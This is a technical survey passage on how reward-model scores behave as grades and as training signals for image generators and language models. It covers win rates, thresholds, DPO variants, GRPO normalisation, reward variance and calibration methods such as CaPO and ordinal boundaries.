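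Xu and colleagues found that such averages can rank generators as people do. They had each of six generators produce ten images for each of 100 prompts, and people ranked the best image from each generator. The ImageReward averages gave the same order as the human ranking, while CLIP's averages had a rank correlation of 0.60 with it.

An average ImageReward score can only be interpreted alongside the prompts used. DALL-E 2 averaged 0.21 on prompts from real users and 0.54 on captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of photographs. Openjourney fell from 0.26 to −0.05 and from first place to third. A shift shared by all the generators could not have moved these two in opposite directions, so either their relative quality or ImageReward's errors depend on the type of prompt. Nobody ranked the MS-COCO images by hand, so it is unclear which.

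Training a method and its evaluator on the same data can also inflate the average score. Li and colleagues trained on Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore, and their method had the highest PickScore average in every comparison. Some of that lead may come from learning the particular tastes of Pick-a-Pic's users. Their results are more convincing because they include ImageReward, which was trained on other annotators' preferences, and a survey in which people preferred their images to those of every competing method. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) goes further and evaluates finished images only with metrics other than the judge that selected them. This removes the inflation caused by selecting images the judge overrates, provided the other metrics do not overrate them too.

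### Win rates

A win rate is the share of prompts on which one generator's image scores higher than another's. It requires only the correct order within each prompt, so it is safer than an average when a one-point difference may not mean the same thing on every prompt. But it ignores the size of the differences. If a new generator scores 0.1 higher on nine prompts and 2 lower on the tenth, it has a 90 percent win rate and a lower average. The win rate is misleading if the tenth image is much worse, but not if that prompt merely has unusually spread-out scores, which would distort the average.

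Pham and colleagues report average scores for PickScore and HPSv3, but for ImageReward they report the share of prompts on which each method ranks first. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and one of their datasets, their method had slightly higher averages than ordinary DPO trained on four times as many human labels (21.91 against 21.88 on PickScore, and 5.19 against 5.15 on HPSv3). But on ImageReward it ranked first on 22.4 percent of prompts, against 26.9 percent for ordinary DPO. Because both the scorer and the statistic differ, we can't tell from these figures which one caused the reversal.

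First-place shares also depend on which other methods are compared. The five methods' shares add up to 100 percent, so adding a near copy of one method would split its wins. A method that came second on every prompt would get zero. Direct win rates between two methods avoid this dependence, and Li and colleagues report those as well as averages. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) converts scores into win rates before training instead of afterwards.

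### Pointwise scores and thresholds

Image researchers call a reward model pointwise if it scores one image at a time. *PosterReward* (2026) describes this as the dominant kind and lists CLIPScore, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward as examples. The term describes only a model's input and output, and all of these except CLIPScore were trained on comparisons. The ability to score a single image is therefore no evidence that a model's scores are suitable for use with a threshold.

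Some newer models learn absolute scores. In *RationalRewards*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) start from preference pairs and have a larger vision-language model rate each image separately from 1 to 4, with an explanation of the original preference as a hint. They then train a smaller model to produce such ratings. But they report its accuracy as an evaluator on pairs, which doesn't test whether a 3 means the same thing on different prompts.

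Human scores may also be partly relative. In *Z-Reward* (2026), annotators first score images by a written standard, then adjust the scores by comparing images for the same prompt. The adjustment gives finer distinctions within a prompt, but a model given one image at a time lacks the other images that the annotators used for comparison.

Another approach is to change the scale. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) checks each image against a list of weighted criteria, subtracts penalties for errors, and divides by the total points available for that prompt. An image that earns 12 of 20 points and loses 2 for errors gets 50 out of 100. Dividing by the total prevents prompts with long lists from dominating an average. However, a score of 50 is not equally good on every prompt, since one may ask for three easy objects and another for three difficult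 ones.

The most defensible threshold among these examples comes from *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026), because the benchmark's developers chose it by checking agreement with human judgments, and a threshold needs an outside standard of this kind. The benchmark asks generators to draw both ordinary scenes and versions in which a law of nature has changed. A vision-language model scores each image from 0 to 1 on a list of questions, and if the ordinary scene scores below 0.5, the generator gets no credit for the altered ones. Chen and colleagues' result with the same cut-off shows that the check matters, because the fact that 0.5 suits one scorer is no evidence that it suits another. A new scorer or a new kind of prompt would need a new check.

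## Training experiments: what a signal must get right to train well

A score that fails as a grade may still train a policy well if training depends only on which of two responses is better, as in DPO.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model needs only to preserve order. They call a reward model order-consistent if, for any two prompt–response pairs,

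[r̂(x₁, y₁) − r̂(x₂, y₂)] · [r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)] > 0,

where r is the true reward and r̂ the learned score. The product is positive when both differences have the same sign, so the learned score must be an increasing function of the true reward. As the earlier table of uses showed, this is more than best-of-n requires but can be too little for reinforcement learning, which also depends on the sizes of the differences.

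If a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, developers don't need the Bradley–Terry loss. Sun and colleagues tried a simpler method that labels each winning response 1 and each losing response 0, then trains an ordinary classifier to predict the labels, ignoring which responses were paired. The score is the classifier's log-odds of a win. They compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models, two datasets and existing reward models in place of human labellers. Each trained model picked the best of 500 responses, and the reward model that had supplied the labels scored the picks. The classifiers generally did better. Bradley–Terry models were ahead when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong, but their performance fell more than the classifiers' as the error rate rose towards 38 percent.

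The classifier's success shows that best-of-n only requires ranking responses to the same prompt. Every pair has one winner and one loser, so when both answer the same prompt, the average label for that prompt is one half, however good the responses are. A classifier that fitted these labels perfectly could pick the best of 500 responses to one prompt, but it would be useless for filtering a pool of many prompts.

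Comparing responses to different prompts produced even better reward models, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar. Sun and colleagues tested similar responses by pairing the two middle-ranked ones out of ten. Reward models trained on these pairs often gave no improvement, while those trained on comparisons across prompts gave some. The advantage of comparing across prompts shrank when they paired the best response with the worst.

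All these runs selected among finished responses. Sun and colleagues chose best-of-n partly because running PPO for every setup would have taken too much compute. Their results are therefore strong evidence that getting the order right is enough for selection, but only indirect evidence about training.

### Learning from pairs of weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained policies on pairs of responses whose absolute quality was deliberately low. They proposed that a policy can learn from the difference between two responses even if it already writes better ones. In their first test, they took a public preference dataset and removed all responses from models about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the remaining preferred responses lowered its average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1. Training it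 instead with DPO on the same responses, each paired with a worse one, raised the score to 64.5.

They then tested the idea on a quality that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings in a response.

| Training of Llama 3.2 3B | Average number of headings |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
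| DPO, one response with 3 headings preferred to another with 3 | 6.1 |

The last two rows show that the increase came from the direction of the difference, not from DPO in general. The figure of 81 also shows a danger of training on order alone. The pairs indicated that more headings were better but not how many were enough, and the trained policy turned nearly every word into a heading.

Geng and colleagues next applied the method to Tülu 3 8B, an open language model. Its developers had built its preference data with much larger models and used GPT-4o as the judge. Geng and colleagues replaced that data with responses from two small models and always labeled the response from the larger of the two as better.

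| Preference data | Benchmark score of the model that wrote the preferred responses | Tülu's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Several models, mostly much stronger | 63.0 |

The best cheap dataset matched the original. GPT-4o agreed with only 80.5 percent of its labels, but relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o did not help, and the final score was 62.9.

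A simple mathematical case shows how two poor teachers can improve a better student. Suppose three classifiers each add up weighted features of an input and output "yes" if the total is positive. For normally distributed inputs, a classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and the correct weights. If the cosine of this angle is 0.8 for the student, 0.7 for the better teacher and 0.3 for the worse one, their accuracies are 79.5, 74.7 and 59.7 percent.

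Training the student to prefer the better teacher's answers moves its weights in the direction of the better teacher's weights minus the worse teacher's. This difference has a component of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 along the correct weights. The rest comes from the teachers' errors, which in a problem with many features are usually almost perpendicular to the student's errors and to each other. If all these errors are exactly perpendicular, adding 0.1 times the difference to the student's weights raises its accuracy to 80.0 percent. Adding 0.3 times the difference instead lowers it to 79.3 percent, because the teachers' errors have built up. Geng and colleagues prove more generally that the student very probably improves if there are enough features and training stops early enough.

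In 21 datasets made from pairs of Qwen models, Tülu's score also rose with the average quality gap between responses until the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then levelled off. Two datasets made Tülu worse, both with preferred responses from Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model and rejected ones from its 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. In these cases, the DPO loss fell even though both responses became less likely, because the rejected one's likelihood fell more. Geng and colleagues suspect that Tülu was unlearning good behaviour, since even the rejected responses were much better than its own. Ranking the responses correctly was therefore not enough to improve Tülu, although weak pairs worked surprisingly well.

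### Why order cannot settle every choice

DPO gives a pair of outputs the same weight whether the difference between them is trivial or vital. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always make up for the missing information about how much the difference matters. Their proof needs only two policies that differ on two prompts, say a medical question and a request for a poem. One policy gives the better medical answer and the other writes the better poem. No other policy is available.

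Suppose two developers both prefer the first policy's medical answer and the second policy's poem. One cares more about medicine and prefers the first policy overall, while the other cares more about poetry and prefers the second. Because they agree about each prompt, they produce identical preference data. An algorithm that uses only this data must return the same policy to both developers, so one gets the wrong policy. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because the developers would agree on those too.

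The theorem rules out an algorithm that always succeeds, but it does not show that failures are common or serious. If a third policy gave both the better medical answer and the better poem, both developers would want it, and the ranking of outputs within each prompt would be enough to identify it. The theorem matters in practice only if training has to accept worse outputs on some prompts to get better ones on others.

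Whitfill and Slocum looked for such trade-offs by tracking the loss on 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27 percent of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Trade-offs could explain this, but so could mislabelled pairs, and the policy's answers to those prompts may not have become worse.

### How much the missing information can cost

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, study how bad a policy trained on comparisons can be, even when the comparisons are unlimited and error-free. They assume that a language model learns a set of strategies in its initial training, and that later training only changes which strategy it applies to which prompt. Since the model cannot distinguish all prompts perfectly, it must sometimes use one strategy for many of them.

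The following example uses illustrative numbers and has the same form as one of theirs. The model can't tell three prompts apart, so it has to choose one strategy for all of them.

| Strategy | Value on prompt 1 | Value on prompt 2 | Value on prompt 3 | Total value | Pairwise wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

Strategy C has the highest total value, but A wins more comparisons. When every pair of strategies is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks them by total wins, so training would favour A. Zhao and colleagues call a strategy like C a "compromise candidate", a term from voting theory. A model that could recognise the third prompt would do better than C by using A for the first two prompts and B for the third.

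Zhao and colleagues prove that every pretrained model and every training algorithm has some objective for which this problem is severe. If the model has m strategies and there are far more possible prompts than strategies, the best achievable policy can be better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as √m. This is a worst case, and nobody knows how many strategies a real language model has, so we can't use the theorem to predict how far an ordinary training run will fall short of the best policy.

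Disagreement between labellers gives some information about the strength of a preference, but only under the right assumptions. Zhao and colleagues also consider a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which a labeller chooses a response worth u₁ over one worth u₂ with probability u₁/(u₁ + u₂). Multiplying both values by ten leaves this probability unchanged, so no number of choices can show that one prompt matters ten times as much as another. The possible loss then grows in proportion to m. In theory a few absolute ratings would fix this, since a number proportional to (log m)² keeps the loss within a constant factor.

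They suggest that compromise candidates help explain why preference training has done less for reasoning than training on answers that a program can check. Their example is backtracking, in which a model stops to recheck and correct its work. They used Gemini 2.0 Pro in place of a human labeller and gave it two correct answers to each of 50 questions, one with backtracking and one without. It chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases.

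Suppose direct answers are correct 70 percent of the time and answers with backtracking 90 percent of the time, independently. A labeller who chooses the direct answer whenever it is correct will choose it in 70 percent of pairs. Only the backtracking answer is correct in another 27 percent, so it wins those. The comparisons therefore favour the less accurate strategy, even if correctness matters far more than brevity. Zhao and colleagues' experiment supports the assumption about labellers, but they did not train a policy on Gemini's choices, so the experiment does not show how much backtracking a trained policy would lose.

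### Training on how much people would pay

Whitfill and Slocum used their willingness-to-pay labels to supply the missing information about importance. Their method, cardinal DPO or CDPO, replaces DPO's loss with

{β log [π(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x)] − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − w}²,

where w is the amount a labeller would pay to get y′ instead of y. DPO keeps rewarding a wider gap between the two responses, while CDPO aims for a gap of size w, so the most valuable improvements get the widest gaps.

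The labellers said that naming an amount made each judgment only 6 to 10 percent slower. They did not pay the amounts they named. Each pair in the training data had an amount from just one labeller. On a small separate set, different labellers agreed about 67 percent of the time.

The first experiment was small enough to test the theorem directly. Each trial used two policies that differed on only three prompts, so people could judge each policy as a whole. Each algorithm set a mix of the two policies, which counted as correct if it gave more weight to the policy people preferred. CDPO was correct in 90.3 percent of the 401 trials and DPO in 83.3 percent.

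The two methods disagreed in only 48 trials. CDPO was correct in 44 of these and DPO in 16, because trials where people had no preference counted as correct for both. The overall difference of 7 percentage points has a standard error of 1.4, so it is unlikely to be chance. But Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after it gave promising results, which may have exaggerated the difference. The result also shows that order alone usually led to the right choice.

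A second experiment used a reward model for both the labels and the final evaluation. CDPO trained on the exact score differences and achieved a 50 percent higher average reward than DPO, which used only the signs of those differences. This shows how much strength of preference could add if labellers could report it perfectly.

The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the human labels.

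| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response on held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, for differences in substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, for differences in style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better on the pairs that labellers considered important and worse on style, which its loss should encourage. But in the first row, neither policy did much better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Whitfill and Slocum report no error bars for these results. If the Arena-Hard test used the benchmark's usual 500 prompts, the difference of 2.1 points amounts to about ten prompts and has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points. Both policies lost the vast majority of their comparisons with GPT-4, so the relative gain of 55 percent is small in absolute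 terms. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the methods differed by at most 0.4 points.

The results also depended heavily on the constant β, which was 0.1 in the table. At 0.01, CDPO favoured the preferred response on 65 percent of held-out pairs and DPO on 50 percent. At 0.25, both favoured it on only 34 percent.

The first experiment is good evidence that strength of preference can change which policy is best. This happened in at most about one trial in eight, and the theorem doesn't require it to happen more often. The evidence from full-scale training is much weaker. It points in the direction the theorem suggests, but it doesn't establish that developers who collect only choices end up with noticeably worse chatbots.

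### Near-equal scores in GRPO

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pref-GRPO* that dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, damages image generators when the scores in a group are almost equal. The table compares two groups of four images for the same prompt.

| Rewards | Values | Standard deviation | Training signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly different scores | 4.00, 3.50, 3.00, 2.50 | 0.56 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
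| Nearly equal scores | 3.03, 3.01, 2.99, 2.97 | 0.02 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Win rates for either group | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.37 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

A gap of 0.02 points, which may be only noise, changes the policy as much as a gap of half a point. Wang and colleagues call this an "illusory advantage", where "advantage" is the technical term for the training signal.

Their method replaces the scores with win rates. A pairwise reward model, which picks the better of two images, compares every pair in the group. An image's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. Wang and colleagues expect this to help partly because win rates are spread between 0 and 1 and so have a larger standard deviation than the scores.

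That explanation is incomplete, because their method also divides the win rates by their standard deviation. After this division, the squares of a group's signals always average 1, unless all the rewards were equal. The last row of the table shows that the signals can end up exactly the same.

Win rates do make a difference when scores are unevenly spaced. Scores of 3.30, 3.01, 3.00 and 2.99 give signals of +1.73, −0.50, −0.58 and −0.65, so most of the training signal comes from the first image. Using win rates instead would lower its signal to +1.34 and raise the second image's to +0.45. This limits the damage if, for example, the reward model scored the first image highly only because it overrates dark pictures.

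Another solution would be to subtract the mean without dividing. The largest signal would then be 0.75 for the clearly different scores and 0.03 for the nearly equal ones. Wang and colleagues object that smaller signals slow the policy's drift towards whatever the reward model overrates but don't stop it.

The paper tests its method by training FLUX.1 on 5,000 prompts, with eight images per prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the trained model's images on UniGenBench, the paper's own test of how well images follow prompts. Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators on 83 percent of the points they checked.

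| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 1.34 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 1.38 |
| UnifiedReward scores converted to win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 1.39 |
| Win rates from the pairwise model | 69.46 | 70.53 | 1.44 |

Training on HPSv2 scores made the images increasingly oversaturated, and their quality collapsed around step 160 while the score kept rising. Training on UnifiedReward scores made the images unnaturally dark. Wang and colleagues saw neither problem with their own method.

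The fourth row is the most informative because it keeps the same scorer and changes only the form of the reward. On UniGenBench, converting the scores to win rates added 0.70 points, while using the pairwise model added another 5.14. Most of the improvement came from a better judge, although Wang and colleagues describe relative comparison as the main stabilising factor. They base this partly on sample images, which became less dark when training used win rates from the same scores. So win rates may make training more stable even if they raise benchmark scores only slightly.

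Random errors in the comparisons did limited harm. When Wang and colleagues reversed 10 percent of the pairwise model's choices, the UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above the result of training on UnifiedReward scores. The extra comparisons increased the time for computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict training results?

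Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-n performance well, with the correlation of 0.87 given earlier. Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B with PPO, and the benchmark predicted those results much less well.

The untrained policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained with DPO on similar preference data averaged 60.3. Reward models with low RewardBench 2 scores generally gave poor results. But those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 trained policies about as good as the DPO version, so choosing the most accurate of them made little difference.

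Some of the most accurate reward models trained poor policies. These reward models had been built from a different language model than the policy, such as Llama 3.1 Instruct, or trained on different prompts. Changing the penalty for drifting from the starting policy did not solve the problem for those built from a different language model. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning. They advise developers to apply a successful reward model's recipe to their own policy instead of downloading the highest-scoring model.

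In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, which presents the benchmark *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes to test the link between benchmarks and training. They used nine reward models to build DPO datasets from the same 128,000 responses to 8,000 prompts. They then trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset and collected 12,190 votes comparing the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena.

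The table shows two measures of each reward model on a set of hard prompts. The first is pairwise accuracy against human choices. The second is how closely the reward model's ranking of 20 language models, based on many prompts, matched the human ranking.

| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Rank correlation over 20 language models | Arena score of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
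| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) 8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork (Gemma 2) 27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The untrained Llama scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no improvement. The best policy scored 44 points above the worst, which means that people would prefer it to the worst about 56 percent of the time.

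Across the nine rows, the Arena score correlates at 0.71 with pairwise accuracy and at −0.05 with the rank correlation. Frick and colleagues found the same pattern in their full analysis. In the clearest case, the Gemma-based Skywork model ranked the 20 language models more accurately than any other reward model, but it had the lowest pairwise accuracy and did not improve the policy. Errors on single responses can average out when a reward model evaluates whole systems, as they did for Landesberg's judges, but DPO needs a correct choice for each prompt.

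Nine policies are too few to measure such correlations precisely, and the 0.71 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.9. The two InternLM2 models also had similar accuracy, yet their policies ended up 31 points apart. Frick and colleagues got a better prediction, with a correlation of 0.80, by giving most weight to the kinds of prompt on which each reward model was weakest. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any area. However, they tried many combinations of measures and categories, so the correlation for the best one is probably too high.

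### Accurate scores that train slowly

Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores, which matters when reinforcement learning uses the scores directly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* using reward variance, the variance of the scores over the responses that a policy is likely to give to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such responses.

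Suppose a policy's responses are half good and half mediocre, and almost never terrible. Two reward models score the responses between −1 and 1.

| Response | Probability | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Almost 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Mediocre | Almost 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Terrible | Almost 0 | −1 | 0 |

Model A orders all three pairs correctly. Model B wrongly places the terrible response above the mediocre one, so its accuracy is only 67 percent. In the simplest kind of policy, which has a separate adjustable number for each response, reinforcement learning changes that number in proportion to

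π(y|x) [r(x, y) − average reward].

For the good response this is 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025 under model A and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 under model B. Model B is less accurate, but it pushes the policy towards the good response 200 times as hard. Its error does no harm at first, because the policy almost never gives the terrible response.

Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance slows training for language models in general. The minimum time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer. For the simplest kind of policy, they prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one. In their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training with a learned reward model sometimes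 produced a better policy than training with the true reward, because the learned model's scores varied more.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant would increase the variance, so Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. This doesn't help model A if terrible responses take up most of that scale. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, helps in this example because a group with equal numbers of good and mediocre responses gets signals of +1 and −1 from either model. But it would also amplify any noise in model A's scores, the problem Wang and colleagues describe. Razin and colleagues say their conclusions also hold in practice for GRPO, so the division evidently doesn't fully remove the disadvantage of low variance.

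Reward variance depends on both the policy and the reward model. If another policy often gave terrible responses, model A would separate them clearly from the rest and train that policy quickly. A benchmark with a fixed set of responses therefore cannot identify the best reward model for every policy. This dependence may partly explain why accurate reward models failed in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs when they came from a different language model than the policy. However, Malik and colleagues did not report the variance in those runs, and the reward models may simply have been less accurate on responses from an unfamiliar policy.

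## Trials of methods that turn a ranking score into a grade

A developer who needs grades can train a new model on ratings or try to convert existing ranking scores. Pairwise training leaves those scores without a common zero, a dependable unit or a pass mark, so researchers have tried supplying a reference point, a better unit and an outside standard.

### A reference point: win rates against other samples

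CaPO, the method in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, replaces an image's raw score with its average predicted win rate. The generator makes N images for a prompt (sixteen in the main experiments), a reward model r scores them, and image i receives

R(xᵢ) = [1/(N − 1)] Σ σ(r(xᵢ) − r(xⱼ)),

where the sum runs over the other images. Each term is the Bradley–Terry probability that people prefer image i to image j.

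Suppose four images score 2, 1, 1 and 0. The first has predicted win probabilities of 0.73, 0.73 and 0.88 against the others, so its calibrated reward is their average, 0.78. The middle two get 0.50 and the last gets 0.22. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change these rewards, and the same is true in GRPO. Raising the top score from 2 to 6 raises its calibrated reward only to 0.99, so one extreme score has limited influence.

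CaPO then pairs the best image with the worst and trains the generator on the pair. It uses the same kind of loss as cardinal DPO, but with the difference in win rates in place of willingness to pay. The researchers compared CaPO with ordinary DPO and with identity preference optimisation (IPO), which aims for the same gap on every pair. The table shows how often images from the trained Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) beat those from the original, according to automatic scorers. MPS is a model of human preference, and VILA predicts how attractive people will find an image.

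| Scorer used for training | Scorer used for evaluation | DPO | IPO | CaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPS | MPS | 58.5% | 56.8% | 61.1% |
| VQAScore | VQAScore | 50.6% | 51.9% | 53.2% |
| VILA | VILA | 81.8% | 76.1% | 83.1% |
| VILA | VQAScore | 46.4% | 48.5% | 49.6% |

CaPO did best in each row, and in the last row its agreement with the prompt fell less than DPO's. But none of the comparisons included a model trained on differences in raw scores, so they can't show whether the gain came from using win rates or from using the size of the differences.

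The effects were smaller when people judged the images. Five raters judged each of 200 pairs, and CaPO's images won 54.5 percent of the votes against the original SDXL and 52.0 percent against a version trained with DPO on human preferences. Even if all 1,000 votes were independent, the standard error would be 1.6 percentage points, so the 52.0 percent result is compatible with no difference.

The calibrated reward is still relative to the generator. For any two images, σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, so the average win rate in every group is exactly one half, whether its sixteen images are excellent or botched. A filter that pooled these win rates would lose differences in quality between prompts, as reference centring did in Poolwise.

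The same image can also get a different grade when it is compared with different images. If its raw score is 2, its win rate is 88 percent against images that score 0, 50 percent against images that score 2, and 12 percent against images that score 4. An image that wins 90 percent of comparisons against last year's generator may therefore be worse than one that wins 60 percent against this year's. A fixed set of reference images would solve this problem for a single prompt, but grades would be comparable across prompts only if the reference images were equally good on every prompt.

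None of this harms CaPO's training, which compares images only within a prompt. Win rates also help when developers combine several reward models, because they put all the scores between 0 and 1. That common range does not guarantee a common unit, however. VQAScore is not a Bradley–Terry model, so the researchers convert two of its scores, s and s′, into a win rate with

s^α / (s^α + s′^α).

The paper sets α = 1, which gives an image scoring 0.9 a 60 percent chance of beating one scoring 0.6. Setting α = 4 would raise that chance to 84 percent, and only human choices between images could show which value is right.

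### A unit: learning how much better one response is

Some preference datasets record whether one response is slightly better, better or much better. Developers have used these labels to give strong preferences more weight, as in HelpSteer2-Preference, or to require a wider score gap for them. Both approaches need hand-chosen constants. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead learn the boundaries between the levels along with the scores.

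Their model places boundaries on the gap between two scores. For example, the boundaries between "equal", "slightly better", "better" and "much better" might lie at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching negative boundaries for the opposite preference. The probability that a labeller's answer falls above a boundary ζ is σ(gap − ζ). A gap of 2 then gives a 27 percent chance of "much better", 35 percent for "better", 20 percent for "slightly better", 11 percent for "equal" and 8 percent for the opposite preference. Training adjusts the scores and boundaries to make the labellers' actual answers probable.

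The same boundaries apply to every prompt, so the method gives the gaps a common unit. It does not affect the prompt offset, which cancels before the model applies the boundaries. The method also needs a rule to set the size of the unit. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model already places every training pair in the right interval, multiplying all scores and boundaries by the same number above 1 lowers the loss further, so they add a penalty on large boundaries to stop this growth.

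On RewardBench, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, with an average gap of 3.83 points in the wrong direction. The new model ranked 282 pairs wrongly, with an average gap of 0.50. Afsharrad and colleagues interpret the 87 percent drop in the gap as better calibration, but the penalty keeps the new model's raw scores small, and dividing the old model's scores by 7.6 would have produced the same drop without correcting any errors. The drop in the number of errors is better evidence of improvement because it does not depend on the scale of the scores. Across three language models and two datasets, the method had a higher RewardBench average than all three hand-tuned alternatives in three of six cases.

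They tested strength more directly by predicting the labels on 448 new pairs. There were seven possible answers, from much worse to much better.

| Method | Exactly right | Within one level | Average error in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries learned with the scores | 29.7% | 72.5% | 1.06 |
| Required gap, boundaries fitted afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% | 2.18 |
| Soft labels, boundaries fitted afterwards | 12.9% | 47.8% | 1.73 |
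| Weighted loss, boundaries fitted afterwards | 10.9% | 37.1% | 2.67 |

The model that learned boundaries and scores together predicted strength best, but it was exactly right on fewer than a third of the pairs, compared with 60 percent of its training pairs.

The researchers conclude that fitting boundaries afterwards can't replace joint training. But their test put the methods that do this at a disadvantage, because it fitted the boundaries to the same pairs that had trained the scores. A network often gives wider gaps to pairs it has already seen, so boundaries that suit those pairs may be wrong for new ones. This would explain why the average error of the required-gap method rose from 0.99 levels on the training pairs to 2.18 on the test. Fitting the boundaries to a separate set of labelled pairs would make the comparison fairer.

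*ResponseRank* needs only the order of the preference strengths. Kaufmann and colleagues sort a group of comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and put an artificial item with a fixed value of 0 at the end. The reward model then learns score gaps that make this order probable. At each position in the order, the probability that a given comparison comes next is its e^gap divided by the sum of e^gap over all items not yet placed, including the artificial item.

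Suppose a group contains one strong preference and one weak one. If the model's score gap between the preferred and rejected responses is 2 for the strong preference and 1 for the weak one, ResponseRank gives the correct order a probability of 0.67 × 0.73, or 49 percent. If the gaps are swapped, the probability falls to 22 percent. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is the same in both cases because the preferred responses still lead by 2 and 1. With only one comparison in a group, ResponseRank reduces to Bradley–Terry.

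The benefits in real language data depended on where the strength information came from. Kaufmann and colleagues used a dataset in which four people had judged each pair. Ranking pairs by how much the annotators agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry. Ranking them by the strength annotators stated raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Response times did not help, perhaps because the annotators also had to give reasons for their choices, which took extra time.

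Agreement supplies the repeated votes that ordinary preference data lack, but it doesn't measure how much an improvement matters. The experiment also measured only ranking accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues propose measuring learned strength by correlating the absolute sizes of true and predicted gaps, but nobody knows the true gaps outside simulations.

### Ordered levels for single responses

Labels for single responses can constrain the offset as well as the unit. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents a reward model, OPRM, that gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. It derives these from how likely the language model is to write each digit next. The final score is the average rating, weighted by those probabilities.

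OPRM first trains on preference pairs by maximising the chance that a rating drawn for the preferred response exceeds one drawn for the other. Suppose the preferred response has a 70 percent chance of an 8 and a 30 percent chance of a 6, while the rejected one is equally likely to get a 7 or a 5. The preferred response gets the higher rating 85 percent of the time, and the average ratings are 7.4 and 6. If all four ratings were three points lower, the averages would be 4.4 and 3, but the chance would still be 85 percent. A scale with fixed ends therefore doesn't remove the free offset.

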